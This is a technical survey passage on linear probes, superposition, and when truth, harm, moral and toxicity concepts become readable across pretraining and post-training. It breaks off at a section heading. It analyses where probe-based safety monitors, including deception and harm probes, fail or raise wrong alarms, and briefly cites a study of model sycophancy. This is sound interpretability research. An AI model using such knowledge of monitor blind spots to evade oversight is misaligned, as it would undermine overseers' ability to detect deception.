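In the smallest case, two features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of each other. Errors on f₁ have a weight of 1 and errors on f₂ have a weight of I, which is at most 1. The network can store f₁ alone and always read f₂ as 0, at an average cost of I·p. Or it can store both in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

The readings ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are then correct unless both features are on. In that case h = 0 and the network misses both, so the average cost is (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheaper when

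p < I/(1 + I)

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of equal importance, where the limit on p is one half. With I = 0.1, the network should drop f₂ unless p is below 9%.

At the limit, the two solutions have the same loss, but the direction for f₂ has length 0 in one and length 1 in the other. A tiny change in p or I therefore makes the best solution jump from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks over a range of sparsities and importances.

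This jump occurs between fully trained networks as the training data change, so it doesn't imply that a feature appears suddenly during a single training run. The toy networks also showed jumps during training, but the formula above can't predict them because it doesn't include training time.

### When interference spoils a probe

Shi, Li and colleagues show that the best linear reconstruction of f₁ from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. That sounds fatal for a linear probe, but AUROC only requires positives to score above negatives. When f₁ is on, h is 1 or 0, and when f₁ is off, h is 0 or −1. A positive never scores below a negative, and they tie only when both score 0, so

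AUROC = 1 − ½p(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is 0.995. The threshold that turns a probe's score into a yes or no has the same function as the ReLU.

Interference becomes serious when features that share a dimension occur together. Suppose f₂ is on in 90% of the cases where f₁ is on and in 1% of the others. Most positives then score 0, just like most negatives, so the AUROC falls to 0.55. A network trained on such data would probably avoid this arrangement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how correlated features can have directions whose interference strengthens the signal. But training fits the arrangement to the pretraining text, and a monitor may run on text that combines features in unusual ways.

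Some interference between features destroys information. Three features can share two dimensions by pointing 120 degrees apart, and a ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly when only one is active. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as if none were active, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two cases.

### How many features can a layer hold?

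Suppose a layer has d dimensions and at most k features are active on any input. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, the active features' overlaps with the direction being read all have the same sign and add up to about k/√d. Keeping this total below an error ε then takes about k²/ε² dimensions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that this estimate is nearly the best possible. With ε fixed, about k² log N dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every feature on every input, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(N/k) are necessary. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function hardly helps. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features that explains the activation needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions. A layer can therefore represent features as directions but have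 too few dimensions for linear probes to read them all.

Typical inputs are easier, because the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that for random directions and any given set of k active features,

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

dimensions are enough to keep all interference below ε with probability 1 − δ. Take a million features, 20 of them active, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%. The formula gives about 3,060 dimensions, which is fewer than Qwen2.5-7B has. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every possible input would need about 103,000. Both numbers depend only weakly on N, so the number of features active at once matters much more than the number the model knows.

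Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative because those models' feature directions are not random. The theorems also concern reading all features at once, so they don't imply that any particular concept must be hard to read. Training could give that concept more room than the others.

The same model gives a rough AUROC for a single concept. If the concept has strength a and k other features of strength 1 are active, the gap between the classes is about s = a√(d/k) standard deviations. With d = 3,584, k = 100 and a = 1, the gap is 6 and a probe is almost perfect. With a = 0.1, the gap is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.66. Crowding therefore mainly hides weak features, including those still growing early in training.

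*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes under increasing crowding. With 10,000 hidden features, the probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of feature recovery, where 1 is perfect. A sparse search given the true directions scored at least 0.83, even on data unlike the training set.

### Weekdays on a circle

Other features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. They searched for these features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. They found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. Experiments that changed the activations suggested that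 Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months.

No single direction puts the days of the week in order. Along the direction that points at Monday, Sunday and Tuesday both score cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62. A linear probe can still detect Monday, because Monday scores 1 on that direction. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space.

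A label that alternates around the circle is harder for a probe to read. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed 2N points on a circle and gave neighbours opposite labels. A probe needed a polynomial of degree N to separate them. So if the twelve months were evenly spaced on a circle and the layer held nothing else about them, a probe would need a polynomial of degree six to separate odd months from even ones.

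The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues reported that times of day move an activation towards the neighbouring weekday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did, and pushing it along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states, which would make each one easier to detect.

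Concepts in arithmetic can take up even more dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that probes could decode 89% of the 1,620 cases tested, and that the typical probe used nine dimensions. The dimensions used for different concepts often overlapped, so a high score for one concept did not show that the model had a structure for that concept alone.

### Agreement between two variables

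The earlier variables b and c, each 1 or −1, represent whether a speaker believes a claim and whether they assert it. The speaker is insincere when b and c differ, which is the XOR rule again. If a layer has one direction for b and another for c, and all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for insincerity that uses these directions has an AUROC of 0.5.

Extra dimensions don't help a linear probe unless the network has computed something new in them. When Lee and Kondor placed two such variables in a 64-dimensional space, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time. A quadratic probe, which can also use products of the vector's entries, was always right.

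When singular words are more common than plural ones, a linear probe can score well on subject-verb agreement even if the model has no single direction for it. Suppose three quarters of subjects and three quarters of verbs are singular, and they are paired at random. A probe that adds up how singular the two words are would detect agreement with an AUROC of 0.90, because most matching pairs are singular. But it would rank every matching plural pair below every mismatched pair.

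Lee and Kondor tested subject-verb agreement with activations from three Pythia models. Linear combinations of existing probe scores reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, while a probe based on the product of two such combinations reached 0.90 to 0.96. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the models had never compared them, and the product probe made the comparison. In a safety example, the label was whether a model had either complied with a risky prompt or refused a harmless one. The linear probe scored 0.906 and the product probe 0.976. Uneven frequencies could explain the high linear score.

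A later layer can turn the relation into a direction with only two neurons:

ReLU(b − c) + ReLU(c − b) = |b − c|

This sum is 2 if belief and assertion differ and 0 if they match, so a linear probe on the neurons' outputs can read it. The probe may still learn something simpler. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading the XOR of two features required weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for one feature alone. A penalty on large weights would therefore favor the single feature.

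### Rare, broad and relational safety concepts

None of these theorems is about harm or deception, so applying them to safety concepts is an inference. If f₂ is a rare concept with frequency q, and it shares a dimension with a feature of frequency p, then dropping f₂ adds I·q to the loss and sharing adds (1 + I)pq. Both are proportional to q, so in this small case rarity alone never makes dropping the concept the better choice. But the benefit of storing f₂ also shrinks in proportion to q, which should make it slow to learn.

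In a more crowded layer, with 20 active features in 3,584 dimensions, interference adds an average squared error of about 20/3,584 = 0.0056 to the reading of a feature, even when that feature is absent. Dropping the feature adds an average squared error of only q, the fraction of inputs in which it occurs. With a purely linear readout, a feature that occurs in fewer than one in 180 inputs would therefore not be worth storing at full strength. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter out most of the interference, so a rare concept such as deception would not necessarily be dropped.

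A broad label such as harm may cover several directions. Suppose there are 11 equally common kinds of harm, and a probe for each kind separates it from harmless text with a gap of s = 4. If every pair of directions has cosine similarity c, the best single direction for all 11 kinds keeps a fraction √((1 + 10c)/11) of that gap.

| Similarity between kinds of harm | AUROC of one probe for all kinds | AUROC of a probe for one kind, tested on another |
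|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0 (right angles) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for 11 categories of refusal, with some pairs nearly orthogonal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two categories in Gemma-2-9B about 75 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.26. With similarities like these, a single probe would still work fairly well, but one trained on only one category could miss others.

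Evidence is mixed on whether models represent harm as a single direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared weights of all 55 probes. That suggests one shared harm direction, but they trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten safe ones, and a common baseline could make the probes look alike. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes still detected the harm accurately, so the original direction did not hold all of the information.

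Deception is the clearest example of a concept that is a relation, in this case between what a model believes and what it asserts. Even if belief and assertion are both linearly readable at some layer, whether they conflict may become readable only in a later layer that compares them. A linear deception probe doesn't need this comparison if its data hold either belief or assertion fixed. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses a model's activations at the tokens of a prewritten denial to measure whether the model knows the answer. Because the model always denies knowing, the denial is a lie exactly when the model does know, so the probe only has to read whether it knows.

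### What a stronger probe can show

More labels help a linear probe find a weak direction in a crowded layer, but they can't make a balanced relation linearly readable, because even the best possible linear probe for it has an AUROC of 0.5.

Non-linear probes can compute scores that no single weighted sum can. Shah and colleagues, for example, took the highest score from their 55 probes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds polynomial terms to a linear safety monitor so that it can use more computation on difficult inputs. For a vector with 3,584 entries, a full quadratic probe needs about 6.4 million weights for the products of entries, including squares. A probe that multiplies two linear scores needs only about 7,200. In Lee and Kondor's agreement test, this smaller probe also did better on new examples than the full quadratic probe, which fitted its training data almost perfectly.

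A quadratic probe computes the product of belief and assertion itself, so its success doesn't show that insincerity is linearly readable. The probe would detect insincerity at any checkpoint where belief and assertion are each linearly readable, even if the model never compares them. The first checkpoint where it succeeds is therefore the one where the later of the two became readable. To find when the model starts comparing them, researchers would have to find when a linear probe for insincerity starts to work on data in which all four combinations of belief and assertion are equally common.

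## When do truth, harm and moral content become readable in pretraining?

The theories predict that a model first learns concepts that can be identified from single common words, and later learns concepts that are rare or depend on several words together. Studies of training checkpoints mostly find this order. Probes detect morally loaded words within the first few thousand steps, while probes for truth keep improving through most of pretraining. But the earliest detections come from datasets in which the words alone are often enough to predict the label, so the order may reflect the datasets as much as the models. The evidence on harm is weaker because it comes mostly from probes for toxic language, with few controls.

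### Moral words first, moral sentences later

The most detailed timeline comes from Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B, which used a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The probes had to tell apart two sentences that differed in only a word or two. In each layer, their input was the average of the activations over all tokens in the sentence. The table gives the first checkpoint at which the average accuracy across layers reached 0.70.

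| What differs within a pair | Example | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| A positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| A mild word that changes the moral sense | bread for a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
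| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The theories predict this order. The word "betrayed" is enough to decide the label, whereas "hungry" is morally neutral until the model combines it with the gift of bread. The results also fit the linear theory's prediction that weaker associations grow more slowly once they have started. Accuracy on morally loaded words rose from 0.59 in the untrained network to 0.94 by step 4,000 and then levelled off, while accuracy on the two harder datasets rose more gradually.

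However, Reblitz-Richardson warns that the dates also track the accuracies in the words-alone column, and comparing the probes with that column makes the two early dates look doubtful. At step 1,000, the probe for morally loaded words had an accuracy of 0.76, ten points below a classifier that counts words. The sentiment probe had 0.79 at step 2,000, against 0.80 for word counts. Only the two later probes had beaten their baselines by the dates in the table. If a concept counts as readable only once its probe beats word counts, morally loaded words became readable somewhere between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and they may not have come first.

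The late date for grammar may also depend on the test. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The OLMo-2 probes used activations averaged over all tokens in a sentence, which discards word order unless the model has recorded it in the activations. This could also lower accuracy on the two harder datasets. In the finished model, the best single layer reached 0.86 on the third dataset, so the 0.77 in the table is not a limit on what the model represents.

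### Testing on new kinds of moral sentence

The transfer test trains a probe on three of the four constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. It is therefore better evidence that the model represents moral content and not just particular words. When Reblitz-Richardson ran the test on the finished model, the probe averaged 0.85 on the unseen construction, while a word-counting classifier averaged 0.60. The probe still scored 0.81 on the construction with the weakest word cues, in which a judge takes a gift to free either an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

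A probe could pass much of this test by detecting whether a word is pleasant, because the moral sentence often contains the more pleasant word, as with "protect" and "humiliate" or "safe" and "hurt". A classifier based on word counts can't use this cue, because training on "protect" teaches it nothing about "safe", but a language model gives the two words related vectors. The pairs about the target of an action are evidence against this explanation. In those pairs, the moral sentence contains "hungry" or "shivering" and the other contains "wealthy" or "bored", so a probe for pleasant words should often choose wrongly, yet transfer was at least 0.80 on every construction. A baseline that uses word vectors instead of word counts would help settle the question.

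Transfer levelled off near step 9,000 and held steady through the last checkpoint. Over that period, the best layers stayed in the middle of the network, between the eighth and the tenth.

### Noise and the size of activations

Accuracy on morally loaded words stayed near 0.95 after step 4,000, so it can't show whether the representation kept changing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured fragility. He added random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of an activation and found the critical noise, which is the smallest σ at which the trained probe's accuracy drops below 0.60. A concept with a low critical noise is fragile.

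The bell-curve model from the first section shows what the critical noise depends on. Let D be the distance between the two class averages along the probe's direction, and v the standard deviation within each class. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the accuracy after adding noise is

Φ(D / (2√(v² + σ²)))

This equals 0.60 when √(v² + σ²) ≈ 2D. For an accurate probe, v is small compared with D, so the critical noise is about 2D. If every activation in a layer doubles in size, then D, v and the critical noise all double, but the probe's accuracy without noise stays the same.

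This confound explained most of the changes in the initial results. The critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which made the concept look more fragile. It was also up to 15 times higher in late layers than in early ones, but activations in the late layers were about eight times larger. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size at each checkpoint, the critical noise was similar at the two steps (13.8 and 15.0) and only about twice as high in late layers as in early ones.

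The corrected measure showed one difference that accuracy did not. Reblitz-Richardson continued training three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on the writings of Darwin. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three, between 0.74 and 0.75. The corrected critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The effect is small, and the confidence interval for the difference between the statements and the tales only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91). If the effect is real, repeating a moral rule in a fixed form produces a representation that is equally readable but easier to disrupt with noise.

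### A slow curve for truth

Probes for truth improve much more slowly. Wu and Wei built their truth dataset from short statements about 37 relations, such as where someone was born or which party they belong to. The false version of each statement uses an answer that is true of somebody else. They tested probes on relations left out of the training data, so a probe might have to judge who is married to whom without having seen any statement about marriage.

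They trained probes on 20 finished base models (models that have had no post-training) from five families, with between 32 and a million labels. The error, 1 − AUROC, followed a power law in model size. For the seven Qwen2.5 models and a large probe that reads every layer at every token, the law is

E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The error falls by 14% when N doubles, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. The other families followed laws of the same form, with reductions of between 7% and 24% per doubling.

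E(N) is the error with plenty of labels. With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels this is 0.5, which is chance, and it falls towards E(N) as D grows. It gets halfway there when D = B/√N. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400, so a model with one billion parameters needs 3,400 labels to get halfway and one with 16 billion needs 850.

These laws are fitted to measurements and don't follow from any of the theories of feature learning. Wu and Wei also tested the laws as forecasts, fitting them to a family's smaller models and then predicting how well probes would do on the next size up. In 72% of these tests, the predicted error was off by no more than 0.02. By the fitted size law, a Qwen2.5 model needs about six billion parameters to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on truth. With that threshold, truth does not become readable in the smaller models at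 any point in training.

Wu and Wei also trained a simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, on checkpoints of OLMo-3 with a million labels. The table shows results for the 7B model, with the gap s between the classes calculated from the bell-curve formula.

| OLMo-3 7B checkpoint | Error | AUROC | Gap s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.80 |
| End of stage 1 (about step 1.4 million) | 0.151 | 0.849 | 1.46 |
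| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.77 |

During stage 1, the gap grew by only about 0.3 for every tenfold increase in training steps. The 32B model's error started lower and also fell steadily, from 0.177 at step 15,000 to 0.103 at the end of stage 1 and 0.072 in the released model. With a threshold of 0.70, truth becomes readable in the 7B model before step 10,000, but with a threshold of 0.90 it is not yet readable even in the released 7B model, whose error was 0.111.

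Stage 2 lowered the error by 30% even though it is far shorter than stage 1, which is a problem for any theory that predicts readability from the number of steps alone. Either the different mix of text in stage 2 or the falling learning rate could be responsible.

### Why one curve levels off and the other does not

These results are compatible because the datasets require different amounts of knowledge. To separate "betrayed" from "greeted", a model must learn the moral associations of a limited set of common words, after which accuracy can barely improve. The truth dataset covers hundreds of thousands of people, places and works, many of them obscure, so each new fact the model learns can improve accuracy a little.

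By a rough calculation, common and rare facts could become linearly readable at very different points in pretraining. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B had a good linear map for a factual relation once its subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times. Suppose the same threshold applied to single facts in OLMo-3 7B, which reads about 7 million tokens per step. A fact that appears once in 10 million tokens would reach it at around step 1,400, and one that appears once in 10 billion tokens would reach it at around step 1.4 million, when stage 1 ends. Linear readability would then level off almost immediately on a dataset of common facts, but improve throughout stage 1 on a dataset that mixes common and rare facts.

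Probes do reach the ceiling on easy truth datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about which class an animal belongs to. When the same network had random weights, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, which agrees with the prediction that random features contain no facts. Wu and Wei found that probes on some public safety datasets were near the ceiling with only 32 labels. So how quickly truth becomes readable depends heavily on which facts the dataset tests.

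If a model has learned a fraction q of the tested facts, the earlier formula gives AUROC = 1 − ½(1 − q)². By this formula, the OLMo-3 errors would mean that the 7B model had learned 24% of the facts by step 10,000, 45% by the end of stage 1 and 54% after stage 2.

Measurements on Pythia-6.9B show that the formula's predictions are too optimistic. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how many facts the model completed correctly and how well a linear probe classified the preceding statements as true or false. The table compares the probe's results with the formula's predictions.

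| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC from the formula | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

At step 5,000, the model could already complete nearly half of the facts, but truth was only weakly readable. This fits the prediction from small transformers that facts come first and a truth direction later, although here the two rise together for most of training. The probe scores are noisy. The AUROC in the untrained network was 0.38 instead of the expected 0.5, so an error of 0.1 is quite possible. Some of the correct completions may also have been guesses, for example from a name that sounds French. But the shortfall in readability is larger than 0.1 from step 3,000 onwards, so learning a fact does not seem to be enough to make its truth readable.

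### Toxicity, harm and bias

The idea of following safety concepts through pretraining goes back to Qian, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024). They trained linear probes on 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for five properties: whether an answer is true, whether a statement about a minority group is toxic, whether a text respects privacy, whether it expresses a stereotype, and whether someone has tampered with its spelling. For all five, accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. Probes on the middle layers were the most accurate.

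By the standards of the later studies, these results are weak evidence about the order in which concepts become readable. Qian and colleagues split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, and in their main results they don't compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the words. The tampered sentences had random changes in capitalization, which an untrained network could probably detect. As in the OLMo-2 study, accuracy can stop rising while the representation is still changing, so the flat part of the curves doesn't show when learning ended.

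They also estimated how much information each layer shares with the input and with the label. Information about the label kept rising throughout pretraining, while information about the input first rose and then slowly fell. They describe these phases as fitting and compression. If this is right, the model gradually discards variation unrelated to the label, which is one of the two ways training can widen the gap s. The truth direction was already useful halfway through pretraining. Adding the direction from that checkpoint to the finished chat model raised its share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, while adding the chat model's own direction raised it to 70%.

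Experiments that change the training data can test whether frequency causes a concept to become more readable. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, from none to 25% of the total. They then trained toxicity probes on the attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with the most 4chan text than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

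The direction of this effect agrees with the linear theory, in which the strength of an association is its frequency times its effect on the output. But the effect is small for such a large change in the data, perhaps because filtered web text already contains enough about insults and minority groups to make toxicity fairly readable. The model with 4chan text also trained on 28% more text in total, which could have helped by itself. Li and colleagues compared only finished models, so they didn't test whether toxicity became readable earlier. In a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations, they found that the direction for a rare feature overlapped more with other directions, but less so as the feature became more common. Interference should therefore affect a probe less when a concept is common, as the theory of superposition suggests.

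Evidence on social bias comes from what models prefer to say, not from probes. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, gave models pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, such as calling the people of a country "lazy" or "diligent", and counted how often the stereotype got the higher probability. In OLMo-2 1B, this share rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, or 7% of pretraining. (All four dates in the moral study fall within the first 0.3%.)

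Yahia and colleagues then compared these preferences with the training text. For each pair, they calculated how much more often the words of the stereotype occur together than chance would predict. This measure is close to the quantity that determines the order of learning in Karkada and colleagues' theory of word vectors. It was unrelated to the model's preferences before training, but the two correlated significantly from step 2,000 onwards, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This supports the view that models learn word-level associations first, though it doesn't show when a probe could read them.

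Other behaviour settles much later. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that pretraining checkpoints barely predict the questions on which the finished model will give in to user pressure.

None of these studies tracked harmful requests through pretraining with matched harmless ones. Wu and Wei built such pairs but probed checkpoints only for truth. The prediction that harm becomes readable early is therefore based on results for toxicity and moral vocabulary. It might fail for Wu and Wei's pair about twenty-pound notes and stage money, because the model must have learned that copying the notes is a crime and that printing stage money is legal.

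### What a fair test would control

A fair comparison between concepts would use the same model, checkpoints, kind of probe and number of labels. The existing studies differ in all of these. The probe for moral content spread over several words was trained on 160 pairs, or 320 sentences. Under the label law for Qwen2.5, a truth probe on a billion-parameter model would have an error of 0.47 with 320 labels, barely better than chance, and 0.15 with a million. Simpler probes need fewer labels, but the last-token probe on the released OLMo-3 7B still had an error of about 0.21 with 1,000. With as few labels as the moral study used, truth might have looked unreadable for most of pretraining.

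Small test sets add noise to any estimate of when a concept becomes readable. The same moral dataset has 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences, so the accuracy in a single layer is uncertain by about five percentage points. If accuracy rises slowly, that alone could shift the point where it crosses 0.70 by thousands of steps. It probably explains much of the range from 4,000 to 7,000 steps between different splits of the data.

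Individual words should also not predict the label. In the moral pairs, "protect" marks the better sentence and "humiliate" the worse one. A stricter dataset would use each word equally often on both sides, for instance by pairing protecting a friend with protecting a criminal, and exposing a criminal with exposing a friend. A classifier using only word counts would then score at chance for every concept, so differences between baselines couldn't produce the order in which the concepts become readable. The truth dataset comes close to this, because every false answer is true of someone else, but some of its statements can still be judged from spelling alone. One test statement gives Gen'ichi as the given name of Genichi Kawakami, and a classifier with no knowledge of the facts reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation.

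Frequency and complexity need separate tests, because the word-level concepts in existing datasets are probably also the common ones. An experiment could probe four groups at every checkpoint, including the untrained network: common moral words, rare moral words, common combinations of mild words, and rare combinations of mild words. The linear theory predicts that a word ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become readable. The staircase results predict that a combination needs little extra training if one of its words is already a partial cue, and much more if none is. If rare words became readable as early as common ones, or if combinations with no partial cue became readable as early as single words, the theories would be wrong about the order, even though existing measurements appear to support it.

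## Does post-training create safety directions or reuse existing ones?

Post-training seems mostly to reuse existing directions. Probes can read truth and harm in base models, and fine-tuning on bad advice appears to strengthen a persona that the model could already represent. Refusal is the main exception, because post-training seems to build a new link from harm to declining the request. The evidence is most limited for long reinforcement learning runs, where new directions are most likely to form.

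### Fine-tuning as a small change

Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. The kernel regime could describe fine-tuning better than pretraining, because a pretrained model may need to change only a little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for kernel behaviour. A first-order expansion must predict how each step changes the output, and the gradients ∇f(x; θ) must stay close to their values at the pretrained weights. These gradients are the features, as in the neural tangent kernel, but here they come from pretraining instead of random weights.

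Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning meets both conditions in the infinite-width limit if the task is "natural". A task is natural if the pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, already solves it so well that the slope of the loss is zero on every example. A base model that answers harmful requests has not solved the task of refusing them, so the theorem doesn't cover the training that first teaches it to refuse.

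Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A kernel method using the pretrained model's gradients performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of these consistently showed kernel behaviour. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. The criteria for kernel behaviour were loose, since the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

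Post-training uses far more data than this, so the weights have more opportunity to move. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep them close to the pretrained weights θ₀ by adding (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the loss. For a squared loss, they prove that the distance travelled by time t is at most a constant times

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

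which never exceeds 1/λ. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. They stress that ordinary fine-tuning need not be close to linear, although *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports measurements on LLaMA-3-8B that support the lazy picture.

### How a refusal spreads

The kernel shows why refusals learned from a few harmful requests could spread to others. The gradient of the output with respect to one layer's weights is ghᵀ, where h is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its pre-activation. For two requests x and x′, a layer therefore contributes

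(h·h′)(g·g′)

to K(x, x′). A training step on x′ has a large effect on x if the pretrained model already gives them similar activations and similar gradients.

Suppose that all requests share an activation component of length 1, and that harmful requests also have +δ along a harm direction v while harmless ones have −δ. Let g be the same for all of them, with length 1. The kernel is then 1 + δ² for two requests of the same kind and 1 − δ² for two of different kinds. Now train on n harmful requests with refusals and n harmless ones with answers, all with equal force. The refusal score of a new harmful request changes in proportion to

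n(1 + δ²) − n(1 − δ²) = 2nδ²

If δ is zero, the model can't learn to refuse only the harmful requests this way. If δ is 0.1, learning takes 100 times as long as with δ = 1, and by then the weights may have moved too far for the kernel view to hold. So if a little fine-tuning produces selective refusals, the base model probably already separated harmful from harmless requests.

The same calculation shows how training can create a safety direction just by linking two existing directions. The total weight change is proportional to gvᵀ, where v is the old harm direction and g is a direction that already raised the refusal score. The change adds g to the layer's output in proportion to the input's component along v. After training, a probe on the next layer can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests along g, which it couldn't do before. This calculation is for one simplified layer and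 doesn't prove that language models behave the same way.

### What each view predicts for probes

According to the feature-learning view, long or reward-based training changes activations enough to create directions that the base model lacked. The table lists what each view implies for probes. These implications are inferences, since neither theory covers using one model's probes on another.

| Test | Post-training reuses directions | Post-training creates directions |
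|---|---|---|
| Run a base-model probe on the post-trained model | It works about as well | It may work, but misses what is new |
| Train a new probe on each model | Similar AUROC | Higher AUROC after post-training |
| Read the post-trained model's direction in the base model | It already tracks the concept | It does not track the concept |
| Fine-tune several copies separately | One direction, predictable from the base model | Directions may differ |

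The last row is the weakest test. Model copies that start from the same weights and train on similar data receive similar gradients, so they could end up with similar directions even if fine-tuning created them. A shared direction is evidence of reuse only if researchers can also find it in the model before fine-tuning.

A drop in a probe's accuracy can also mislead. If post-training shifts every activation equally, an old probe's scores all rise or fall by the same amount. Its AUROC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off would raise too many or too few alarms.

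### Truth barely moves

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed a truth direction in each by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions were very similar, and the base model's direction could still steer the post-trained model's judgement of what is true.

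Post-training also barely changed where the models store facts. Du and colleagues copied activations from a true statement into a false one, one layer and token at a time, to find which ones changed the model's true-or-false output. In the Llama models, the maps of these effects before and after post-training correlated with each other at about 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones.

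Wu and Wei trained new probes on each model, so their results show how readable truth is but not whether its direction stayed the same. The table gives the error of a last-token probe on OLMo-3.

| Model | Labels | Base model | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B | 1 million | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B | 1 million | 0.072 | 0.062 |

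With a million labels, the gap s between true and false statements in the 7B model rose from 1.73 to 1.85 during post-training, a small increase compared with the growth during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, produced the whole gain, and later stages changed the error by at most 0.002. With 100,000 labels, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models had errors 13 to 40% lower than the base models.

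After post-training, the probes' error fell by about a quarter to a third with 1,000 labels but by only 14% with a million. Amplifying an existing direction should have roughly this effect, because it mainly helps probes with few labels. The small gain with a million labels is harder to explain by amplification alone. But Wu and Wei present every statement as a user's message, a format that post-trained models have been trained on more, so the gain does not necessarily mean that post-training created a truth feature.

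### From harm to refusal

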